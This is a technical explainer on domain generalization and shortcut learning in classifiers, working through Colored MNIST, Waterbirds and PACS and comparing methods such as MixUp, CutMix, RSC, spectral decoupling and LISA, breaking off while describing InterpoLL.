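# Domain generalization methods and whether they prevent failures caused by shortcuts

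## What is domain generalization, and how does a shortcut make a model fail in a new domain?

Domain generalization is the problem of training a machine learning model on data from one or more sources so that it stays accurate on data from a source that was not in the training data. Researchers call each source a domain, or an environment. A domain can be a hospital, a camera, a drawing style or any other condition of data collection that affects the data. Models often do badly in new domains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) lists self-driving systems that struggle with unfamiliar light and weather, and medical systems that are trained on one hospital's data and do poorly at other health centres.

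A frequent cause of such failures is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not where people will use the model. Researchers have proposed dozens of training methods to improve how models perform in new domains. Seven well-known ones are MixUp, CutMix, representation self-challenging (RSC), spectral decoupling, invariant risk minimization (IRM), GroupDRO and class-conditional adversarial training (CDANN). They are based on different assumptions about what stays the same across domains, and some require training examples labeled by domain.

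### Training on some domains, testing on another

Take a model $f$ that receives an image $x$ and predicts a label $y$. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz split it into two parts, $f = w \circ \phi$. The featurizer $\phi$ turns the image into a list of numbers, its features, and the classifier $w$ turns the features into a label. In a neural network the classifier is usually the last layer and the featurizer is everything before it. (People also use "classifier" loosely for the whole model.) A loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong each prediction is, and ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

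$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),\,y_i)$$

This average is the empirical risk, so ordinary training is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). If the examples come from several domains, ERM pools them without regard to which domain each came from.

ERM assumes that future examples follow the same distribution as the training examples. Domain generalization drops this assumption. Each training domain $d$ has its own distribution of images and labels, $P(X^d, Y^d)$. The test domain has a different one, and the developer has no data from it. Some property, called an invariance, must still stay constant across all the domains, or the training data would hold no information about the new one. Each method assumes a particular kind of invariance, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) stress in an earlier version of their paper that nobody can test this assumption beforehand.

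Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, write the goal as a worst case. Let $R^e(f)$ be the expected loss of the model in environment $e$. They want the model with the smallest value of

$$\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^{e}(f)$$

This quantity's label, "OOD", stands for out-of-distribution. The set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment in which the model might be used, including many that supplied no training data.

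In domain adaptation, a related problem, the developer also has unlabelled examples from the target domain, where the model will be used. For example, a team adapting a chest X-ray model to a new hospital might have thousands of that hospital's scans without any diagnoses. The team can see how the new scanner's images differ from the old ones and adjust the model accordingly. In domain generalization, the team has to finish training before it has any scans from the new hospital.

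### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the danger with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most of camels show desert. A network trained on them can reach a low error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. The background is the shortcut, and the statistical link between background and animal that makes it possible is called a spurious correlation.

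Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. A spurious correlation can still be present in the data, since cows really do stand on grass in most of the pictures. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on where the model will be used. Grass could work well as a cue in a program that only sorts photographs from one farm.

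ERM does not protect against shortcuts of this kind. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of shortcuts, points out that the average loss does not account for the background or any other side attribute, so any cue that lowers the loss is as good as any other. Shortcuts also tend to be easy to learn. A patch of green is a simpler pattern than the outline of a cow, and networks tend to learn simple patterns first and may then neglect more complex ones. The survey also gives a medical example, in which networks for detecting pneumonia relied on metal tokens visible in X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease.

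### Colored MNIST, a shortcut built on purpose

Photographs make it hard to say exactly how much a model gains from a shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the answer is known. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of grey handwritten digits, and processed each image in three steps:

1. They gave digits 0 to 4 the provisional label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the provisional label 1.
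2. They flipped this label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. They coloured the digit red or green to match the final label, except in a certain share of cases. That share is 20% in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

So the shape of the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. The colour agrees with it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, and only 10% of the time at test. A rule that looks at a single cue therefore has these accuracies, with training domains of equal size:

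| Rule | First training domain | Second training domain | Training domains together | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow the colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Guess at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Combining shape with colour does not improve accuracy on the pooled training data. The colour is right and the shape wrong with probability 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125, while the shape is right and the colour wrong with probability 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125. The colour is therefore right in about 65% of the images where the cues conflict, so the most accurate classifier follows colour in all of them. In the remaining images, both cues give the same label. Shape can still change how confident the model is, but not which label it picks. More training data of the same kind would only bring ERM closer to the colour rule, which scores 10% at test.

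Real networks come close to this. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. A network given only grey images got about 73% in both, so the ERM network was evidently able to learn the shapes. Its 87.4% is slightly higher than the colour rule alone can reach, presumably because it memorized some of the noisy training examples.

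The only sign in the training data that colour is unreliable is that its agreement with the label changes from 80% to 90% between the training domains, while shape's agreement stays at 75%. Seeing this requires knowing which domain each image came from. Once the domains are pooled, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape 75%, and the data would look exactly the same if colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both domains.

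The details of "Colored MNIST" vary between papers, so results need to be compared with care. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use red and blue digits and test on each of three domains in turn. Their average over the three domains is not comparable with the single test figure that Arjovsky and colleagues report.

### New kinds of input and changed correlations

In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues distinguish diversity shift from correlation shift. In a diversity shift, some features appear only in the training data or only in the test data. For example, a model trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons faces a diversity shift when it has to classify pencil sketches. In a correlation shift, the same features appear in both sets, but their link with the label changes, as in Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses.

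Ye and colleagues also measure how large each shift is. Let $z$ be a feature that does not itself determine the label, such as colour or drawing style, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probability functions of the training and test data. The set $S$ contains the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two, and the set $T$ contains those that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{S} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

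Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that rarely occur in one of the domains.

Colored MNIST is an easy example if colour is the only such feature. Red and green each cover about half of the images in training and at test, so no colour is new and $D_{\text{div}}$ is 0. For either colour, the probability of the matching label drops from 0.85 in training to 0.10 at test, and the probability of the other label rises by the same 0.75. Each colour contributes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and half the sum over the two colours gives $D_{\text{cor}} = 0.75$. For sketches in a style that never occurs in training, $D_{\text{div}}$ is 1 and $D_{\text{cor}}$ is 0. For real data, which are less tidy, Ye and colleagues estimate the two numbers by training a network to tell the domains apart and then comparing the features it uses.

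The kind of shift affects how a shortcut fails. If a cue from the training data is missing in the new domain, the model's accuracy may fall towards chance. If the cue is still there but now points the other way, the model can do much worse than chance, as the colour rule does with its 10% accuracy. A method may help with only one of these problems. Most of the datasets that Ye and colleagues measured show mainly one kind of shift, but which kind is hard to judge by eye. ImageNet-V2, a newer version of the photograph collection ImageNet, looks almost identical to the original, yet they found a fair amount of correlation shift between the two.

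### PACS, VLCS and Waterbirds

Three other datasets are common in this field. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) introduced PACS as a harder test than earlier collections. It has 9,991 images of seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person) in four domains, which are photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers usually train on three of the domains and test on the fourth, as the survey *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022) describes. The shift in PACS is mainly a diversity shift.

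VLCS is named after the four older image collections that serve as its domains, VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09. It has 10,729 images in five classes, including birds and people. All four domains consist of photographs, so they differ in how the images were collected, not in medium. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted in 2020 that, of the seven datasets they used, only Colored MNIST has domains that change the true relation between image and label. In the others, including PACS and VLCS, the domain changes the images but probably not that relation.

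Waterbirds is closer to the cows and camels. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds from another collection, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Class and background together define four groups. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives their sizes:

| Group | Training images | Test images |
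|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

In the training set, about 95% of the birds of each class appear on their usual background, so a rule that uses only the background is right about 95% of the time. In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so the same rule is right half the time. It gets every image right in the two groups with the usual background and every image wrong in the other two. An average can hide this, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. One ERM model from Sagawa and colleagues had an average accuracy of 97.3% on data with the same mix of groups as the training set, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

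Waterbirds tests correlation shift rather than performance in an unseen domain, because all four groups occur in training and only their proportions change at test time. The dataset also has a small flaw. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) mentions a known labeling error in which three landbird species are marked as waterbirds. A difference of a point or two between methods on this dataset deserves little weight.

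### What each method changes and what it must be told

Every method needs class labels for the training examples, and some also need domain or group labels. A domain label marks the domain an example came from, while a group label marks its combination of class and side attribute, such as "waterbird on land". Banatt, Rajendran and Packer (2023) compared all seven methods in *Target Domain Data induces Negative Transfer in Mixed Domain Training* and separated those that use no knowledge of domains from those that depend on it.

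| Method | What it changes | In brief | Extra labels it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | Data | Trains on blends of two examples and their labels | None |
| CutMix | Data | Pastes a patch of one image into another and blends the labels | None |
| RSC | Features | Switches off the most active features during training | None |
| Spectral decoupling | Outputs | Penalizes large output scores | None |
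| IRM | Features | Favours features for which one classifier is best in every domain | Domain labels |
| GroupDRO | Loss weights | Gives more weight to groups with a high loss | Group labels, or domain labels in their place |
| CDANN | Features | Makes examples of the same class look alike across domains | Domain labels |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested a variant of MixUp that deliberately blends examples from different domains, so it needs domain labels.

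Group labels require more prior knowledge than domain labels. In Colored MNIST, a domain label only records whether an image belongs to the first or the second training set, so somebody could assign it without suspecting that colour matters. Group labels for the same images would have to record the colour of each digit, so somebody must already have guessed that colour is the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that developers use the groups to bring their prior knowledge of the spurious correlation into training. GroupDRO needs these labels for training but not for classifying new images.

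Often nobody has recorded either kind of label. Arjovsky and colleagues use MNIST as an example. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling, a common practice, makes the test data more like the training data, but it also discards the information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

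Merging datasets has the same effect. A developer whose street-scene dataset has too few bicycles may add images of bicycles from another dataset. Banatt and colleagues write that combining datasets before release is very common, especially when they share the same categories. They suspect that even images from two different days could behave like two domains. They call domain labels a necessary precaution for people who assemble their own data, but they see no clear way to make up for missing labels in large existing datasets with an unknown number of domains.

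A developer with such a dataset can still use MixUp, CutMix, RSC or spectral decoupling, but can't use IRM, GroupDRO or CDANN unless someone reconstructs the missing labels or finds a substitute for them. The developer may not notice a problem, because the usual check measures accuracy on a random held-out part of the pooled data. On Colored MNIST, the colour rule would pass that check with 85% accuracy.

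## How do MixUp, CutMix, RSC and spectral decoupling work without domain labels?

MixUp, CutMix, RSC and spectral decoupling each rely on a general assumption about how a good classifier behaves. They can't compare domains, so they can't detect that colour is a less stable cue than shape in Colored MNIST. MixUp makes predictions change gradually from one example to the next. The other three push a network to use more of the cues in an image than it needs, because some of those cues may still work in a new domain. How well this works depends on where the shortcut sits in the image and on whether any training examples contradict it.

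### MixUp

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, train a network on blends of two examples. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and pair each image at random with another from the same batch.
2. Draw a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, $\lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$.
3. Blend the two images pixel by pixel, and blend their labels with the same weight:

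$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

4. Update the network on the blends as if they were ordinary examples.

Each label is a list of numbers with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, a cow blended with a camel has the label "70% cow, 30% camel". The setting $\alpha$ controls how strong the blending is. At $\alpha = 1$, every value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. When $\alpha$ is small, $\lambda$ is usually close to 0 or 1, so most blends look almost like ordinary photographs. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, MixUp becomes ERM. On ImageNet, $\alpha$ values between 0.1 and 0.4 worked best, while with large values the network could not fit the data well.

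Zhang and colleagues developed MixUp to reduce memorization, not to address domain shift. ERM minimizes a network's loss only on the training examples, so a large network can reach a low loss by memorizing them and still behave erratically on inputs slightly different from them. With ResNet-50, a standard image network, MixUp reduced the error on ImageNet from 23.6% to 22.1% after 200 passes through the data, but by only 0.2 percentage points after 90 passes. It had a much larger effect on memorization. When the researchers replaced half of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with random ones, ERM ended with a test error of 44.6% and MixUp with 12.7%.

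*On Mixup Regularization* (2020) shows mathematically that training on MixUp's blends is equivalent to ordinary training on altered examples with random noise added. The alteration moves each image and label part of the way towards the average image and label. This discourages extreme predictions, but it treats all the cues in an image alike.

In Colored MNIST, for example, blending a red digit and a green digit 70 to 30 gives an image with 70% of the red and 30% of the green, and a label mixed in the same proportions. So if colour matched the label in both original images, it also matches the label of the blend exactly. In the pooled training data, colour matches in both originals for 0.85², or about 72%, of random pairs, while shape does so for only 0.75², or about 56%. Colour is still the better cue after blending, so MixUp does not discourage the network from using it.

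Experiments by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, support this. On a version of Colored MNIST in which colour matches the label 80% of the time in training and 10% at test, worst-group accuracy was 0.0% with ERM and 3.1% with MixUp. On Waterbirds, it was 63.7% with ERM and 56.2% with MixUp. A simple classifier given only the network's output scores could recover a digit's colour 83% of the time with ERM and 92% with MixUp, so the MixUp network's outputs depended on colour at least as much. With the groups balanced to remove the spurious correlation, MixUp did slightly better than ERM on both datasets.

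MixUp makes a network less likely to memorize its training images, which could help or harm on Waterbirds, where only 56 training images show a waterbird on land. A network that can't memorize these exceptions may have to use the bird itself to classify them, or it may misclassify them.

### CutMix

Networks tend to rely on the most telling part of an object, such as a person's head, and to neglect other parts, such as the legs. An earlier remedy, Cutout, blacks out a random square of each training image, so that the network sometimes has to manage without the head. The black pixels carry no information, however. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, fill the gap with a patch from another training image:

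1. Draw $\lambda$ as in MixUp. Yun and colleagues always use $\alpha = 1$.
2. Pick a box at a random position in image A. For an image of width $W$ and height $H$, the box has width $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ and height $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, so it covers a share $1-\lambda$ of the area.
3. Replace the contents of the box with the same region of image B.
4. Give A's label the weight $\lambda$ and B's label the weight $1-\lambda$.

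With a mask $M$ that is 0 inside the box and 1 outside it, and with $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the new example is

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M)\odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)y_B$$

For a 224 by 224 pixel image and $\lambda = 0.75$, the box is 112 by 112 pixels. It covers a quarter of the image, so B's class gets a quarter of the label.

CutMix reduced the ImageNet error of a ResNet-50 from 23.68% to 21.40%, compared with 22.58% for MixUp and 22.93% for Cutout in the same experiments. These are the lowest errors reached during training, so they make every method look slightly better than it is. CutMix also raised the network's accuracy at locating objects from 46.3% to 47.3%, while MixUp slightly lowered it. CutMix's gain fits its aim of making the network use the whole object.

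CutMix should be most useful against a small shortcut in one place, like the metal tokens in the pneumonia X-rays, because it makes the token a less reliable predictor of the label. Sometimes the patch covers the token, and the network has to predict the scan's class from the rest of the image, even though that class still makes up most of the label. At other times a small patch brings in a whole token from another scan, but that scan's class receives perhaps 10% of the label.

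CutMix does not remove a shortcut that fills the image, such as the grass in photographs of cows. Almost any patch from such a photograph contains grass, so the share of grass in the combined image roughly follows the share of "cow" in the label. CutMix may even reward the shortcut, because a patch that contains only grass still adds to the cow's share of the label.

Yao and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, by training networks to tell blond hair from dark. Hair colour is linked to gender in these data, and blond men make up less than 1% of the training images. For this dataset, the method they list as plain mixup is CutMix on random pairs. It raised average accuracy from 94.9% to 95.8% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 46.4%.

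### Representation self-challenging (RSC)

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, compare ordinary training to a child who notices that the cats in her picture book have chubby faces and stops learning there. If someone keeps asking her for further differences between cats and dogs, she starts to notice ears and body size. RSC does something similar to a network by taking away the features it currently relies on most. Let $z$ be the features of an image and $h(z)$ the class scores that the classifier computes from them. Each training step has three parts:

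1. **Locate.** Compute the gradient of the true class's score with respect to each feature. It tells how much the score would change if that feature changed slightly.
2. **Mute.** Set the features with the largest gradients to zero. A setting $p$ fixes the percentage of features to mute.
3. **Update.** Compute the loss from the features that are left, and update the whole network.

In symbols, with $y$ as the one-hot label and $q_p$ as the cut-off for the top $p$ percent, the muted features $\tilde{z}$ are

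$$g = \frac{\partial\,(h(z)\odot y)}{\partial z}, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } g_i \ge q_p\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}, \qquad \tilde{z} = z\odot m$$

RSC mutes features only during training. Afterwards the network uses all of them.

Suppose a classifier computes its "cow" score as a weighted sum of four features, with weights of 2.0 for pasture, 0.8 for horns, 0.5 for the coat and 0.3 for hooves. The gradient of the score with respect to each feature is then its weight. If $p$ is 25%, RSC mutes pasture, which has the largest gradient, by setting it to 0. For an image in which every feature has the value 1, the score drops from 3.6 to 1.6, the loss rises, and the update increases the weights for horns, coat and hooves. The weight for pasture doesn't change, because a feature with the value 0 contributes nothing to the update. After enough steps, the weight for horns may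 exceed the weight for pasture, and RSC then mutes horns and trains on pasture.

The example also shows the method's main weakness. RSC mutes whichever feature is strongest at the moment, without any information about which one is the shortcut, so it may well mute a feature that the network ought to use. It also leaves the shortcut in the finished network. The pasture feature keeps its weight of 2.0, and only the other features have grown. This helps when the shortcut is absent in the new domain, as it is for a cow on a beach, but helps less when the shortcut is present and points to the wrong class.

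In an image network, the last features form a 7 by 7 grid of cells with 512 values each. RSC can mute whole cells, which removes a place in the image, or whole channels, which removes one kind of pattern everywhere. Muting channels could reduce the network's reliance on colour or texture, which CutMix leaves mostly unchanged. Huang and colleagues got their best results by using both kinds of muting and muting a third of the features in a third of the images in each batch.

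On PACS, this version raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, from 79.94% to 85.15%. Muting features at random raised it only to 81.22%, so the choice of features mattered. The largest gain was on sketches, from 70.59% to 80.85%. Sketches are the only PACS domain without colour, and RSC should help when a cue is missing. Accuracy on photographs hardly changed, going from 96.28% to 95.99%.

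These gains are probably somewhat too high. Huang and colleagues compared several muting percentages and variants by their accuracy on the held-out domains of PACS, then reported the final result on those same domains. A developer with no data from the new domain couldn't choose the settings this way. The choice matters, since average accuracy in their trials ranged from 81.97% with two thirds of the features muted to 83.95% with one third muted.

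The theory behind RSC also covers only some kinds of shift. Huang and colleagues prove that muting can tighten a bound on the error in new domains, for a simplified model whose features stay fixed. They also assume that one classifier does at least as well as any other in every domain. This is plausible for cats and dogs, because a classifier that has learned what a cat is can also do well on the picture book. Colored MNIST violates the assumption, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in training but worse at test.

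### Gradient starvation and spectral decoupling

RSC removes a dominant feature directly, while spectral decoupling changes the loss function so that a dominant feature interferes less with the development of others. Spectral decoupling addresses gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). According to that paper, networks mostly learn frequent features. This makes them less sensitive to the oddities of single examples, but rare, informative features may never develop.

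Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trace the problem to cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers. Take a task with two classes and write the label as $y = +1$ or $y = -1$. The network outputs a score $\hat{y}$, called a logit, whose sign is its prediction. The product $m = y\hat{y}$ is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the network's confidence. The cross-entropy loss for one example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the strength with which this example pushes the network to change is

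$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The push is 0.5 when the network gives both classes equal probability ($m = 0$), 0.05 at $m = 3$ and 0.002 at $m = 6$. Once the network classifies an example confidently, that example has almost no further influence, whichever feature the confidence comes from.

Now suppose we have 100 photographs of cows and camels. The outline of the animal agrees with the label in all 100, and the background agrees in 95. Let $s$ be the amount the outline adds to $m$, and let $b$ be the amount the background adds when it agrees with the label and subtracts when it doesn't. Then $m = s+b$ in the 95 typical photographs and $m = s-b$ in the five exceptions. At the start, $s = b = 0$, and the total push on the outline is 100 × 0.5 = 50.

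The background is easier to learn, so $b$ grows first. Suppose training has reached $b = 2.5$ and $s = 0.5$:

- In the 95 typical photographs $m$ is 3, and together they push with a strength of 95 × 0.047 = 4.5.
- In the five exceptions $m$ is −2, and together they push with a strength of 5 × 0.88 = 4.4.

Both sets push $s$ upwards, with a total push of 8.9, less than a fifth of what it was at the start. They push $b$ in opposite directions and almost cancel. So the network relies on the background, gets 95% of the photographs right and all five exceptions wrong, and now learns the outline slowly. A large network might also memorize the five exceptions, and then their push would disappear too. If the background agreed with the label in all 100 photographs, none of them would push $b$ down. By the time $m$ reached 6, the total push on the outline would be 0.25, or 0.5% of its initial value.

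Pezeshki and colleagues prove a general version of this for very wide networks, whose training they can approximate with linear equations. If two features are linked through the examples that contain them, making the stronger one stronger still reduces how much the network ends up learning from the weaker one. Weight decay, the common penalty on large network weights, does not prevent this. Their remedy penalizes the square of the logits instead:

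$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\hat{y}_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \hat{y}_i^{\,2}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the blending weight in MixUp. In the equations for training with weight decay, the error on each example depends on the errors on other examples, through the strengths of the features they share. With the penalty on logits, these strengths cancel out and the error on each example develops independently, which is why the method is called "spectral decoupling".

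In the example with cows and camels, the penalty raises the loss when the model is too confident. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss for a single photograph is lowest at $m \approx 1.6$. The total loss is lowest when all 100 photographs have this value, so both $s+b$ and $s-b$ must equal 1.6. The only solution is $s = 1.6$ and $b = 0$, which means the model ignores the background.

This depends on the five exceptions. If the background agreed with the label in every photograph, the loss would depend only on the sum $s+b$. A network with $b = 1.5$ and $s = 0.1$ would have the same loss as one with $b = 0$ and $s = 1.6$, and gradient descent would favour whichever feature is easier to learn. The penalty can therefore help only against a shortcut that some training examples contradict.

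Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on Colored MNIST. It reached 68.4% accuracy in the test domain, against 23.7% for ERM, even though they had pooled the two training domains. Both networks had still learned the colour shortcut, since both scored 9.4% when the digits were removed and only the misleading colour was left. However, the network trained with spectral decoupling was less confident in its predictions from colour, and shape could override colour when both were present. A network trained with IRM scored 49.6% on the same blank images, which is about chance.

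The 68.4% test accuracy must come partly from the course of training and the choice of settings. When the two cues conflict in the pooled training data, colour is right about 65% of the time. The penalty moves the best logit for those images closer to zero but can't change its sign, so the logit still follows colour. A network that fully minimized the penalized loss on unlimited data of this kind would therefore make the same predictions as the colour rule and score 10% at test. Pezeshki and colleagues say that they tuned all the methods on the test domain, and they present the result as a probe of what the penalty can do. Accuracy on the training data was 70.0% with spectral decoupling and 91.1% with ERM, so a developer who compared the two on held-out data from the training domains would probably have kept a network that follows colour.

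On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. GroupDRO, which uses group labels, reached 87.78% in the worst group. The CelebA experiment used a variant of spectral decoupling that pulls the logits towards a chosen value instead of 0, with a separate value and penalty strength for each class, so there are four settings to tune. A higher target for the blond class is enough to make the network predict "blond" more often, which raises accuracy on blond men, the worst group. Some of the gain may come from this shift.

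### Two methods called Mixup

In a table of results, "Mixup" may mean the method of Zhang and colleagues or inter-domain mixup, which always pairs examples from different domains. DomainBed, the test suite of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, lists the inter-domain version simply as "Mixup". *Heterogeneous Domain Generalization via Domain Mixup* (2020) describes two forms, one that blends two domains at a time and one that blends several. Results for these variants don't apply to a developer without domain labels.

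Pairing examples across domains does not in itself break a shortcut. In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 80% of examples in one training domain and 90% in the other. It therefore agrees in both members of an inter-domain pair with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, almost exactly as often as in a random pair.

*FIXED* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out two further difficulties with MixUp. MixUp increases the variety of all features equally and can't separate those that describe the class from those that describe the domain. Blending two examples that differ in both class and domain can then produce an example that lies among the ordinary examples of one class but carries a label halfway between two. These mislabeled blends are more common with several domains, because one class in one domain may resemble a different class in another. *FIXED* uses a separate training objective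 to make features similar across domains, then blends those features and pushes the classes further apart. Unlike MixUp, this method requires domain labels.

### Choosing which examples to mix

Yao and colleagues tried to make mixing work against shortcuts by choosing which examples to mix. Their method, LISA, has two rules. The intra-label rule blends examples with the same label from different domains. The intra-domain rule blends examples with different labels from the same domain.

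In the LISA paper's version of Colored MNIST, a digit's colour counts as its domain. Under the intra-label rule, a red 3 might be blended with a green 2. Both belong to class 0, so the blend keeps the label 0 but mixes red and green, and colour doesn't help predict the label. Under the intra-domain rule, a red 3 might be blended with a red 7. The blend is red whatever the mixing weight, so only shape can account for the label. LISA applies one of the two rules at random, with a probability that the developer tunes.

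LISA's worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST was 73.3%, close to the 75% that a model can reach using shape alone. But in this dataset the domain label is the shortcut itself, so LISA used the same information as a method with group labels. Yao and colleagues also tested upweighting, which gives small groups more weight in training. The table shows worst-group accuracy on four datasets. CivilComments is a collection of online comments that a model has to classify as toxic or harmless.

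| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Mixing random pairs, with upweighting | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.0% | 66.0% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 85.6% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.0% | 89.3% |
| CivilComments | 56.0% | 69.2% | 66.1% | 72.6% |

Upweighting alone provides most of the improvement over ERM on all four datasets. LISA adds between about one point (on Waterbirds) and seven points (on Colored MNIST).

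Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, explain why. A rule for choosing pairs also changes how often the network sees each kind of example. The intra-domain rule on Waterbirds makes this easy to calculate from the group sizes. Every landbird on land needs a waterbird on land as its partner, and there are 3,498 of the former and 56 of the latter. If each training image serves once as the starting point of a pair, the pairs contain these numbers of images:

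| Group | Images in the training set | Images in the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3,498 + 56 = 3,554 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 56 + 3,498 = 3,554 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 184 + 1,057 = 1,241 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,057 + 184 = 1,241 |

Before any blending, the two classes are already equally common on each background, so the background no longer predicts the class.

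To separate the two effects, Teney and colleagues trained networks on the selected pairs without blending them, using five datasets where earlier work had found gains from selective mixup. On Waterbirds, the best selective mixup was no better than the best resampling, and they attribute its whole advantage to resampling. On CivilComments, the best selection rule worked better without blending. In two other tasks, sorting research papers by subject and predicting which patients would return to hospital, blending and resampling each contributed separately.

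The exception was a set of yearbook portraits from different periods, where mixing within the same class clearly helped, although it doesn't change the balance of the classes. Combining it with resampling gave the best result.

Resampling helps only if the test data are more balanced than the training data. The test data were more balanced in all five datasets, and Teney and colleagues think this is partly an accident of how the benchmarks were created. When they swapped the training and test periods of the yearbook data, so that the test data were less balanced, the methods that had helped before hurt performance.

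### Results on WILDS

WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications. Yao and colleagues compared ERM, mixing of random pairs, and LISA on four WILDS datasets whose test domains don't appear in training. They mixed examples with CutMix on the three image datasets and by blending the network's internal features on the Amazon reviews.

| Dataset and task | What is new at test | ERM | Random pairs | LISA |
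|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, tumours in tissue images | Hospital | 70.3% | 71.2% | 77.1% |
| FMoW, land use in satellite images | Years | 32.8% | 34.2% | 35.5% |
| RxRx1, genetic treatment of cells | Laboratory batch | 29.9% | 26.5% | 31.9% |
| Amazon, star ratings of reviews | Reviewers | 53.8% | 53.3% | 54.7% |

The figures are average accuracy for Camelyon17 and RxRx1, accuracy in the worst region for FMoW, and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile for Amazon. Mixing random pairs raised accuracy on two datasets and lowered it on the other two. The gain on Camelyon17 is too small to be meaningful, because results there varied by five or six points between training runs. LISA had the highest accuracy on all four datasets, but on three of them it beat the second-best method by two points or less.

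For Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1, LISA did best when it blended any two examples of the same class, regardless of domain. A developer without domain labels could therefore use this version. Yao and colleagues suggest that it works because domain and label are only weakly linked in these datasets, so there is little to correct with domain labels. Zhang and colleagues had found that blending only within a class brought none of MixUp's usual gains, but they measured accuracy on ordinary test data.

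### InterpoLL: finding the exceptions automatically

LISA's rules against a strong shortcut need to know which examples carry it. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, infer this from the mistakes of a weak model. Their method, InterpoLL, is for text:

1. Train a small language model on the task with ERM. A weak model relies heavily on shortcuts, so the examples it gets right count as the majority and those it gets wrong as the minority.
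2. For each majority example $x_i$ in a batch, pick a random minority example $x_j$ with the same label.
3. Draw $\lambda$ evenly from the range between 0 and 0.5, and blend the features of the two, where $f_{\text{enc}}$ is the part of the main model that computes them:

$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,f_{\text{enc}}(x_i) + \lambda\, f_{\text{enc}}(x_j)$$

4. Train the main model on the blended features with the original label. Minority examples stay as they are.

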